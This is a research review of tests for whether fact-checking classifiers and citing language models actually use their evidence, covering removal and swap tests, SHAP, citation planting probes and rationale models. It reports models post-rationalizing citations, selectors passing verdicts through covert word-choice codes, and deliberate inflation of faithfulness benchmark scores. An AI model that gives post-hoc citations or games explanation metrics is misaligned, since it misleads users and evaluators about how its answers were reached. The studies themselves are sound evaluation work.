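A model trained on complete sentences may behave unpredictably when parts of its input are deleted. If its confidence falls after a deletion, the cause might be the lost information, or it might be that the input is now "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the data the model was trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) attributes the most concrete version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues.

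They reject that version, arguing that when replacing part of the input lowers a given trained model's confidence, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the drop. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data, and it may not. If training included no inputs with deletions, the model's response to them depends partly on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers that training started from. Their example is a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To test how much a word matters, someone replaces it with a blank token. That token never appeared in training, so the model's prediction for it can't come from the training data, yet every importance score depends on that prediction.

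To make such inputs familiar to the model, Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with between 50% and 95% of the text removed at random and the label unchanged. The resulting models handled deletions much better and lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy across six datasets, including FEVER. That loss seems small, but the test then applies to the retrained model, not to one already in use. In fact-checking, this training might also encourage the model to guess from whatever remains of the claim, because a refuted claim keeps its label even after losing most of its evidence.

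Other proposals have different drawbacks. Hooker and colleagues retrain the model on data with the deletions, which can evaluate a large set of explanations but not an individual one. EVAL-X trains a separate model for evaluation, and that model may not behave like the one being tested. Deleting whole sentences may be milder than deleting words, because FEVER classifiers routinely receive sets of evidence with a sentence missing.

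Deliberate manipulation of the scores is a more serious problem. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) dramatically raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. This worked because rationales on their own, and inputs with their rationales removed, look different from normal inputs, so a model can treat them differently. They also found a simple way to inflate EVAL-X scores as far as they liked. Developers can still use removal tests to investigate a model, but a published score is weak evidence that the model is more faithful than a rival, particularly if its developers were trying to score well.

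### Swapping the evidence

A swap test keeps the claim and replaces the evidence with evidence that should change the verdict. If the model still labels "Tim Roth is an English actor" as "supported" when given evidence that he is American, the evidence didn't determine the verdict. The model receives normal sentences in both cases, which avoids the main objection to deletions. However, someone has to write or find the contrary evidence.

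Wikipedia edits can supply some of the evidence for such a test. The review of fact verification describes VitaminC, a dataset that pairs nearly identical passages of evidence, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it. The small differences make the test demanding, because a model can't get both right just by noticing that the claim and the evidence are about the same subject.

Swapping the evidence can still give an ambiguous result. If the verdict doesn't change, the model may have relied on the claim's wording or on information from its training, or it may have used the new evidence but misinterpreted it. If the verdict changes, the difference between the passages mattered, but the test doesn't show which words caused the change.

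*Decodable but Not Faithful* applied this kind of test to FEVER in June 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 50,000 examples, each containing evidence, a claim and a verdict. They also trained a simple classifier, the "consistency head", to predict the verdict from the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. In the evidence-only variant, the head receives only the average of the hidden states over the evidence.

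When the researchers kept the claim and swapped the evidence, this head predicted the new label in about 46% of cases and the original label in about 23%, which leaves about 31% for the remaining label. A head that instead averaged over the claim predicted the new label in 34% of cases and the original in 46%. The researchers conclude that the evidence-only variant is a better test of whether a model reads the evidence.

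These numbers describe the head, so they don't measure how often the model's written verdict changed. The head was right only about 44% of the time on ordinary examples, while the model's written verdicts were right about 81% of the time. The results also come from a single run.

The paper's description suggests that the evidence comes before the claim, which would be a further problem. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its hidden states over the evidence would contain nothing about the claim, and the head would have to predict whether the passage supports the claim without any information about what the claim says. This could explain both the head's low accuracy and why it followed the new label about as often as it was right on ordinary examples. The 46% would then measure how well the label can be predicted from the passage alone, not how well the model uses evidence to check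 a claim.

The paper's other run, with a model trained from scratch, also complicates its conclusion. In that run, a head that averaged over the whole text followed the new label in 98% of swaps that left the claim unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that such heads rely on the claim's wording. The head may have followed the label because the averaged text included the verdict itself.

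### Dividing the credit between sentences

When a verdict comes with ten passages, a user may want to know which ones mattered. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, adapted two general explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to answer this. Both run the classifier many times on the same claim with different subsets of the evidence. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the results, with a weight for each sentence or table cell. SHAP estimates the Shapley value of each sentence or cell, a game theory measure that averages how much a player adds to every possible team.

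With two sentences, the Shapley value of A is the average of what A adds alone and what it adds to B. For the invented classifier that can rely on either sentence:

A: ½ [(0.91 − 0.33) + (0.92 − 0.90)] = 0.30

B: ½ [(0.90 − 0.33) + (0.92 − 0.91)] = 0.29

Sentence A's comprehensiveness score was only 0.02, but SHAP divides the credit between the two sentences because either could have supported the prediction. Their SHAP values and the 0.33 that the classifier gives without evidence add up to the original 0.92. Bussotti and colleagues call the 0.33 the claim/baseline component. For the classifier that relies on "did not", this component would be 0.90, and the sentences would share the other 0.02.

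A large baseline component is a sign that the evidence had little effect on the prediction. It doesn't prove that the claim's wording was responsible, because the baseline component also includes any general bias the classifier has toward one verdict.

The study evaluated five fact-checking systems: RoBERTa, GFCE (a smaller model trained to give a verdict and explain it), Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers ran LIME and SHAP only on the first three, because these methods need hundreds of runs per claim, which would have been impractical through a commercial interface. They tested the systems on four datasets (FEVEROUS, AVeriTeC, SciFact and FM2) and mixed the annotators' evidence with irrelevant passages.

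On average, useful evidence contributed more than irrelevant passages, except when the verdict was "not enough information". But the systems differed a great deal. On FEVEROUS, RoBERTa's "refuted" verdicts depended mostly on useful evidence, while its "supported" verdicts came mostly from the baseline. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may answer "supported" whenever it finds nothing to refute the claim. In this case, the sentences listed under a "supported" verdict would often mislead users, who would naturally assume that the verdict was based on them.

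On AVeriTeC, the baseline dominated every verdict for both RoBERTa and GFCE. Their "not enough information" verdicts also depended heavily on one piece of evidence, which is odd because adding evidence shouldn't usually make a model decide that it has too little. Llama seemed to rely more on its evidence and to spread the credit more widely, but it had only 100 runs per explanation, compared with 500 for the others, so its results are only a rough indication.

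They also tested whether the scores could separate useful evidence from irrelevant passages. SHAP was more accurate than LIME in 62% of comparisons, and LIME and SHAP together beat GFCE's own explanations in 13 of 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall when asked to list the evidence it had used, but such a list is only the model's own report. The comparison can also penalise faithful explanations, because identifying an irrelevant passage that a classifier relied on would count as a mistake.

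LIME also has a mixed record in other tests. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, every method had the same computing budget, but only their own search procedure consistently beat a random search for important words.

### Claims that need several sentences

Deciding which text mattered is harder when a claim combines facts from different pages. One claim in HoVer says that an unnamed organism and Panax are both plant genera, and that the gulf named after the organism is part of a wetland system in Australia. Checking this claim takes one sentence about the wetlands, one about Panax, and one about a palm called Carpentaria. All three are needed, but each also contains irrelevant details, such as the size of the wetlands.

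Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023), in *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification*, trained a program called CURE to select both the sentences and the words within them. The fact-checking model stays frozen, so the search for a rationale can't change how it reaches verdicts. CURE learns which text it can hide while keeping the model's output close to the original, and measures the difference as:

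fidelity distance = ‖f(G) − f(G_R)‖₂

G is the claim with all its evidence, G_R is the version with only the rationale, and f gives the model's raw scores for each verdict. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, so 0 would mean that hiding the other text didn't change the scores. If the scores for two verdicts were (2.0, −1.0) with all the evidence and (1.7, −0.6) with the rationale, the distance would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

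On HoVer, CURE's average distance was 0.2287, compared with 0.8356 for LIME and 2.6125 for SHAP. But CURE was trained to make this distance small, so it had an advantage over methods that weren't. The model was right 80.03% of the time with all the evidence and 76.98% with only CURE's rationales.

CURE also learned from sentences that people had marked as the correct evidence, which could draw it towards text that the model *should* have used. Without these human labels, the distance rose to 0.3469 on HoVer but fell from 0.3204 to 0.2563 on PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims. So at least on PolitiHop, the labels seem to have made the rationales less faithful by CURE's own measure.

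Like sufficiency, the fidelity distance can't show whether the model used the evidence. CURE hides parts of the evidence but leaves the claim in place, so if the model based its prediction on the claim alone, almost any rationale would preserve its output. Ruling this out requires a claim-only test or a swap. Some systems instead restrict the classifier's input. Tests of citations in generated answers face similar difficulties.

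### Choosing a test

| Question | Test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model guess the verdicts in this dataset without evidence? | Train it on the claims alone | Doesn't show whether a model that has evidence takes the shortcut |
| Does this model generally follow the evidence when the claim's wording gives no clue? | Symmetric test set | Gives an average, not an answer about one verdict |
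| Did this verdict depend on this passage? | Comprehensiveness | Can miss a passage that another passage duplicates |
| Is this passage enough to keep the verdict? | Sufficiency or fidelity distance | Gives good scores when the claim alone is enough |
| Would this verdict change if the source said something else? | Swap the evidence | Needs contrary evidence, and the model may misread it |
| How much did each passage contribute? | LIME or SHAP | Needs many runs, and the baseline has several possible causes |
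| Which sentences and words preserve the output on a claim that needs several facts? | A trained rationale extractor such as CURE | Human labels can pull it towards what the model should have used |

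## Testing whether a language model used the source it cites

A FEVER classifier receives its evidence and returns a verdict. A language model that writes an answer with citations also chooses which passages to cite, so a test has to distinguish between where the answer came from and why the model cited that passage. It is easy to mistake a result about the citation for a result about the answer's source.

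### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it points to a document that was in the model's context (the text it received as input), supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their Berlin example, a citation to a document that names Berlin as the capital looks the same whether the model used the document or post-rationalized. Post-rationalization can also produce a wrong citation, such as one to a document that praises Berlin's nightlife but doesn't establish that the city is the capital.

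Citations that a separate search adds after the answer are unfaithful by design. A model that writes its answer and citations together can meet all three conditions, so it is worth testing. Wallat and colleagues derive two consequences of faithful citation and test the second in an experiment. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or get the answer some other way. Second, if someone adds irrelevant text to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

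### The planting probe

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer questions from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia pages can answer. The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a question and five passages, and writes an answer with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage.
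3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its context.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The copied phrase is usually two to four tokens long and by itself contains no information about the question. Wallat and colleagues therefore treat a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

When the researchers planted the phrase in a random passage, the model repeated it in 936 second answers and cited that passage in 116 of them (12%). The citation rate was 57% for passages the model had rated as relevant but never cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The model repeated the original phrase in only 63% to 70% of the second answers.

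### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked how many of these citations the planted words had caused. A model might have cited the altered passage anyway. They therefore compared each result with a control run, in which the context was the same except that it lacked the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | control)

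Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is far smaller than Command R+. The prompt required exactly one citation per sentence. From each cited sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters. After the second run, they looked for the sentence most like the original and checked its citation.

In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage from the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

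The need to measure a control rate depended on where the words were planted. Removing them from a retrieved passage that the model had not cited restored the original input exactly. The model always gave the same answer to the same input, so it would again not cite the passage, and the control rate had to be zero. The rate did have to be measured for passages swapped in from a different question, and the model cited these without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 runs.

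Khan and Bhuyan chose some passages because the model had already cited them for something else, so the control rate for these passages was 100% when any citation to them counted. With planted words, the raw rates were 79% to 90%. Those rates alone would suggest widespread post-rationalization, but subtracting the control rate gave negative attributable rates, between −10 and −21 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the copied claim, the attributable rates were 11 to 20 points, though only one of the four datasets had enough questions for a reliable figure.

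Wallat and colleagues had no such control, but this probably doesn't invalidate their results. They describe checking citations for the copied phrase itself, so the 100% control result doesn't necessarily apply to their 55%. The 57% should also hold if Command R+ always gives the same answer to the same input. The lower rates in the later study may partly come from its format. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it can add the altered passage and keep the original, while Qwen could cite only one of them.

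### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded an agent when its final answer matched a reference answer. The table gives the attributable rates, in percent, for words planted in retrieved passages that the model had not cited.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
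|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ detectably from the original model on any dataset. R-Search had a higher rate than the original model on all four, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. One would expect this if the reward ignores citations, since an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage would get the same reward as one that cites the right passage.

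The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so it could have missed smaller improvements. It also gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The study didn't include a version trained on the same data by ordinary fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

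The low rates on RAGTruth are a reason not to quote a single rate for a model. RAGTruth's passages come from the web instead of Wikipedia and its answers are longer, but Khan and Bhuyan could not determine which difference caused the low rates.

### What a moved citation can show

The probe shows that copied words can change which passage a model cites. Khan and Bhuyan go further and conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. That doesn't follow. The 14% is how often a citation moved after someone planted words from the answer in another passage, and ordinary passages rarely end with such a fragment. The rate for untouched citations could be higher or lower. (On QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, the figure is closer to one in eleven.)

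A moved citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken "Heath Ledger" from the article about him in both runs and chosen the citation by matching words. The first citation would then be faithful, but the probe would count the case as post-rationalization. The probe can also make the reverse error, when a model produces the answer from memory, uses none of the passages, and keeps citing the Ledger article because it fits best. The citation would never move, so the model would pass the test without having used the source.

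Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more innocent explanation for the move. The altered passage does contain the planted words, and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages. A plot summary about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes fairly close to supporting the claim. They haven't checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand, which would show how often this happens. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, so the position may have had some effect.

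Wallat and colleagues name another assumption, that the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer. The model may give the same answer in both runs while drawing on different parts of the context. They suggest examining the model's internal states to check for this.

A careful reader who checks the moved citation would find a plot summary with a stray fragment at the end, which fails any reasonable test of support. Khan and Bhuyan argue that finding the claim's wording there will reassure the reader, and it might reassure some. A post-rationalized citation to a document that names Berlin as the capital is much harder to catch because nothing is wrong with the document.

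### Changing the fact

Testing where an answer came from requires changing the fact in the passages and seeing whether the answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this, the first of Wallat and colleagues' two consequences, in *Cited but Unused*. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They labelled the claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it gave the original. They set aside most cases where the model gave both numbers or neither.

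Given passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. When the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages.

By this definition, the smallest Qwen model answered from memory in 1.2% of cases, the 7B model in 8.2% and the 14B model in 13.3%. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. These are small models, so the rates may not hold for the much larger ones in current products.

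The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory and 93% to 98% of their claims from context. A citation therefore barely indicated whether a claim came from memory or from context.

The rates depend on how far the new date is from the true one. For the 7B model, the rate was 4.6% for a shift of two to five years, 8.2% for the default shift of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for a shift of 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to implausible evidence. Such resistance is arguably correct when, for example, the evidence dates the iPhone to 1967.

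The test also creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. A model may have used the passage when it was accurate and answered from memory only when the passage became wrong. A model that can answer from memory may also still use the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the false passage for 191 of them.

Small oversights can distort such tests. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so the title "2016 Summer Olympics" still contained the right year. Fixing this lowered the rate for the 7B model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

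The researchers also tried to detect answers from memory with entailment models, which did no better than chance. They attribute this to a model answering from memory picking a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail on ordinary passages, as in the Berlin example, but it can't explain this result. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so there was a contradiction that the entailment models should have found but missed.

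Instructions can change how much a model relies on memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that was told to answer only from its context and was given three true but off-topic passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it got 83.7% of the questions right when it had no passages and a different instruction. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt contained a similar restriction, which is another reason not to assume that a moved citation means the model answered from memory.

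### Removing passages

ContextCite and similar methods remove parts of the context and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use a simpler version that removes one sentence at a time. Each sentence c receives the score:

score(c) = Σⱼ JSD[ P(rⱼ | C, Q), P(rⱼ | C without c, Q) ]

C is the context, Q is the question, and rⱼ is the j-th token of the answer. P is the model's probability distribution over possible tokens at that point. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are the same.

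Suppose the answer is the single token "Berlin". A model gives it a probability of 0.90 with the sentence about Germany's capital in the context and 0.50 without it, and the rest goes to one other token in each case. The score is 0.15 bits. If a model has already learned the capital in training, the probability might only fall from 0.99 to 0.98 when the sentence is removed, for a score of about 0.001 bits. The sentence supports the answer equally well in both cases, but the second score would make it look irrelevant.

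Li and colleagues report that their method identified the right sentence about 10.7% more accurately, on average, than earlier methods. A sentence counts as right if the dataset marks it as supporting the answer, so this result measures how well the method finds supporting evidence. A method would lose points for correctly identifying an irrelevant sentence that the model had relied on.

Abbas and colleagues used their own labels to test whether removing context can show if an answer came from the model's memory or from the context. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67 (0.5 is chance), and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without the whole context, at the exact position of the disputed number, and averaged 0.79. Abbas and colleagues consider this too inaccurate to act on and conclude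 that the comparison measures what information the model already had rather than what it used.

Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew by fine-tuning them on a collection of texts. They then asked the models questions, supplying three passages from that collection and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. Four removal-based methods, including ContextCite, could not tell the two kinds of passage apart, and the best was right 52% of the time. But the labels show only whether a passage came from the fine-tuning texts. A model could have learned a passage during fine-tuning and still have used the copy in its context, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answer came from memory or from the context.

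Removing a document is more informative when a model searches in several steps, because a document can affect the search without supporting the final answer. In the earlier example about the founder of Acme, the page that names Mira supplies the next search term. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests for such effects by deleting one document from a search agent's results and replaying the rest of the search. It then measures whether the answer gets worse, the next query finds less of the correct evidence, or the agent needs more steps. Across 23,322 observations, the combined effect was almost uncorrelated with a static score of the document's usefulness (rank correlation −0.026). A list of relevant sources may therefore be a poor record of which documents affected the search.

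### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation. They ran the model twice on the same question, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how far the copied values moved the model towards or away from citing:

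score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term in the score is the model's preference for an opening citation bracket over a full stop. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and 0 after patching, the score is 0.5, so the copied values restored half the difference.

One document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the question asked for the capital of Uganda. Patching the values at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the preference for citing, even though the question was the same in both runs. The model seems to mark a name that also appears in the document and to use this mark later to determine whether to cite. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most important.

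van Dort and Heuss also found that they could change the citations without changing the answers much. When they strengthened the parts of the model that favor citing, it added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, with almost no effect on its answers. They suggest that the model may choose citations in a process that runs parallel to answering. This would explain why planted words can move a citation while the answer stays the same, but they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may still overlap. The study covers one model and mostly uses a single short document at a time.

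A user could also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested what determines the reply in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After each model had answered a simple factual question, they changed its cache, the stored values it uses to write further text. Then they asked the model whether its answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge.

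Replacing or deleting the document's part of the cache never changed the reply, even though the models could quote the new document. The researchers then copied the question-and-answer part of the cache between runs that had the same question and answer but different documents. In every case, the reply matched the run that the copied part came from. So in this setting, the models' replies about the source depend on information left over from producing the answer, and the models don't seem to check the document again.

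The replies may still be inaccurate. When the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models' replies named the document as the source of the answer, but the models could also answer "Paris" when the document was irrelevant. The stored information may record that the document contained the answer, that the model used the document, or both, and Afendulev and colleagues could not tell which.

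## Building models whose verdict must come from the evidence shown

Removal and swap tests are meant to show whether a finished model used its evidence. Researchers can instead restrict the model in advance, so that it receives only the displayed evidence, or so that a fixed rule turns the displayed steps into a verdict. They call many such systems "faithful", but the systems differ greatly in how much of the process they restrict.

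### Selecting a sentence first

In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole input and picks out some of it, and a predictor gives the label from that selection alone. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) builds on a 2016 version by Lei and colleagues, which trains the selector and predictor together using only the correct labels, so nobody has to mark the right evidence. The training also penalises long or scattered selections.

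In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych adapted the idea to whole sentences and tested it on FEVER. Their program creates one candidate by pairing the claim with each sentence of a Wikipedia page, plus one with the claim alone. BERT scores each candidate for "supported" and "refuted" without seeing the other sentences. The higher score is the candidate's confidence, and the candidate with the highest confidence provides both the verdict and the sentence to display.

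The table uses invented scores for the FEVER claim "Joan Crawford has had four marriages."

| Text paired with the claim | Supported | Refuted | Confidence | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| "Crawford married four times." | 4.0 | −3.0 | 4.0 | 0.95 |
| A sentence about her withdrawal from public life | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Training minimises a weighted sum of losses:

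loss = Σ wᵢ · lᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

Here lᵢ measures how badly pair i predicts the correct verdict, cᵢ is the model's confidence in that pair, and τ controls how strongly the weights favor the pair with the highest confidence (the table uses τ = 1). The weights add up to 1, so the model can't reduce the loss by lowering its confidence in every pair. It has to learn to give high confidence to sentences that lead to the right verdict.

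This design guarantees that BERT computed the verdict from the claim and the displayed sentence, but the sentence may not have mattered, because the claim's wording may have been enough. On the symmetric test set, the model's F1 score was 65.1, hardly better than the 64.5 of an ordinary BERT classifier. The model rarely selected the claim alone, but this is weak evidence that it used the sentence, since a model that relies on "did not" in the claim could be just as confident with any sentence attached.

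The model gave the right verdict and a complete set of gold evidence for 72.2% of claims. Also training it on FEVER's evidence labels raised this to 83.9%.

Scoring sentences in isolation also removes context, such as who "he" refers to. The researchers recommend always showing the sentence in its original context. They also built a version that could select two sentences, but it did so for at most 1.3% of FEVER claims, so it is poorly suited to claims that need several facts.

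### When the selection carries the answer

A predictor that sees only the selected text must use it, but may not use it in the way a reader would expect. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a selector that works out the label itself, then picks the first word of the text if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor only has to count the words, so the selection determines the prediction without showing a reader the reason for it.

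*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) lists other codes that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed, such as selecting full stops for one label and commas for the other. Distinguishing "supported" from "refuted" takes only one bit, so even a selector limited to whole sentences could use a code, for instance by picking long sentences for one verdict and short ones for the other. The sentence-level model above has little opportunity to do this because no part of it reads the whole page before choosing.

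Holvoet tested whether such codes develop on FEVER, using only supported and refuted claims. The selector could pick 10% or 20% of the combined words of the claim and the page, and a training penalty discouraged it from picking words from the claim. Without the claim, nobody could know what to verify, and a BERT model trained on the pages alone got only 56% of verdicts right. But the best select-then-predict models picked no words from the claim and still got 78% to 80% right, so the selector must have passed on information about the verdict through its choice of words.

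To measure this, Holvoet gave the same selections to an outside predictor that had not trained with the selector:

unfaithfulness = accuracy of own predictor − accuracy of outside predictor

For the models that left out the claim, this difference was 0.82 − 0.49 = 0.33 on the validation set. The best models trained without the penalty scored only 0.03 and 0.07. However, some models trained without it picked 2% to 4% of the claim's words and still reached 75% to 77% accuracy on the test set, so a code can apparently develop even without the penalty. The measure may overstate the problem, because the outside predictor was trained on complete texts and might do badly on fragments for that reason alone. FEVER systems normally give the predictor the whole claim, so the experiment is better evidence that codes are possible than of how common they are.

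A selection can also mislead when its words carry their ordinary meaning. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a selector chooses a negative label because a text contains the word "Iran", then passes on only the word "disappointed". An outside predictor would also choose the negative label, so Holvoet's measure would miss the problem. Similarly, a fact-checking selector could choose "refuted" because the claim contains "did not", then find a sentence that contradicts the claim. That sentence would be good evidence, but it would misrepresent how the system reached its verdict.

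Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Holvoet added a penalty for differences between the model's own predictor and the outside one. With 20% of the words selected, unfaithfulness in the best model fell from 0.07 to 0.01, and test accuracy was 90% instead of 89%. With 10% selected, unfaithfulness *rose* from 0.03 to 0.12 and accuracy fell from 84% to 80%. Results varied a lot between training runs, so comparing the best runs can't settle whether the repair works.
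- Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, inject noise between the selector and the predictor. They report more plausible rationales and better accuracy.
- *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* uses an explanation method to find the rationales and trains a separate model to predict from them. The two models can't develop a code together, but the first may still choose text to fit a verdict it has already reached.
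- Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal, as *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises it, is to predict from the full text first and then add text to the rationale until it produces the same prediction alone. This guarantees that the rationale is sufficient, but not that it was the original basis for the prediction.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* argues that if people can't understand why the selector chose a rationale, accepting it is no better than accepting an unexplained prediction. This is too pessimistic for fact-checking, where a reader can compare the selected sentence with the claim, but it is a fair objection to treating that sentence as an explanation of the model.

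### Reading the verdict off a proof

Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021), in *ProoFVer*, restrict the last step instead. Their system retrieves five sentences, and a language model called BART then writes a proof that compares the claim with the evidence piece by piece. Each step contains a span of the claim, a span of the evidence and the logical relation between them. The program forces BART to work through the claim from left to right, copy evidence spans word for word, and choose relations from a fixed list:

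| Relation | Evidence span compared with claim span | Effect if the verdict so far is "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Means the same | None |
| Forward entailment | Is more specific, so the claim span follows | None |
| Reverse entailment | Is more general, so the claim span goes beyond it | Not enough information |
| Negation | Denies it ("is not a short story" against "is a short story") | Refuted |
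| Alternation | Is incompatible with it ("novel" against "short story") | Refuted |
| Independence | Is unrelated | Not enough information |

The verdict starts at "supported", and a fixed rule updates it after each step. A second negation turns "refuted" back into "supported", while "not enough information" is final. One claim is "Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors annually", and the evidence describes the castle as attracting that many visitors:

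| Claim span | Evidence span | Relation | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prague Castle | Prague Castle | Equivalence | Supported |
| feeds | attracting | Independence | Not enough information |
| over 1.8 million | over 1.8 million | Equivalence | Not enough information |
| visitors annually | visitors annually | Equivalence | Not enough information |

Almost every word matches, but the proof shows that the evidence has nothing to say about feeding anyone.

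Anyone with the list of relations can recompute the verdict, so this last step is guaranteed, but there is no guarantee that the relations come from the evidence. BART reads the whole claim and all the evidence as it writes them, so it could pick up "refuted" from the claim's wording and write an alternation that leads to that verdict. The selector has a similar problem. The training data may even encourage this shortcut, because FEVER contains no proofs. Krishna and colleagues generated them automatically using dictionaries and databases, and kept only relations that led to the known verdict.

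Two results suggest that ProoFVer does compare the claim with the evidence. After training on FEVER alone, it got 81.7% of verdicts right on the symmetric test set, compared with 68.5% for the next best system. Adding irrelevant retrieved sentences changed its "supported" and "refuted" verdicts in 6.2% of cases, compared with 9.4% to 12.4% for three other systems.

When the proof is wrong, a reader can often find the faulty step. ProoFVer labelled the claim that the television series *Psych* is "neither a drama nor comedy" as supported, although the evidence calls it a comedy drama. It treated "neither" and "nor" as two negations that cancelled out. It also failed to account for the word "mistakenly" in a claim that a song "is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh", and would have produced the same relations without that word.

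Krishna and colleagues also asked 15 researchers and data scientists to predict the system's verdicts. Participants were right 82% of the time with the proofs and 69% with only the retrieved sentences. The task did not measure whether they could tell when a verdict was wrong.

### A verdict for each phrase

In *LOREN*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2020) built a system to show which part of a false claim is wrong. It splits "Donald Trump won the 2020 election" into "Donald Trump", "won" and "the 2020 election". For each phrase, it generates a question and finds an answer in the evidence. To judge "won", it replaces the word with the answer "lost" and compares the new sentence with the claim.

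A claim should be supported if all its phrases are, and refuted if at least one phrase is. Otherwise, there is not enough information. LOREN uses a version of this rule for probabilities:

P(supported) = Π sᵢ

P(refuted) = 1 − Π (1 − rᵢ)

Here sᵢ and rᵢ are the probabilities that the evidence supports or refutes phrase i, and the remaining probability goes to "not enough information". Suppose s is 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95 for the three phrases, and r is 0.02, 0.90 and 0.02. Then P(supported) = 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, and P(refuted) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90.

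However, LOREN's final verdict comes from a neural network rather than from these formulas. The network takes the full claim and evidence as input along with the phrase verdicts, so its verdict need not depend on the phrase verdicts. Training only encourages the final verdict to match the combined phrase verdicts. Chen and colleagues measure faithfulness by agreement, the share of claims for which the two match, and report 96%.

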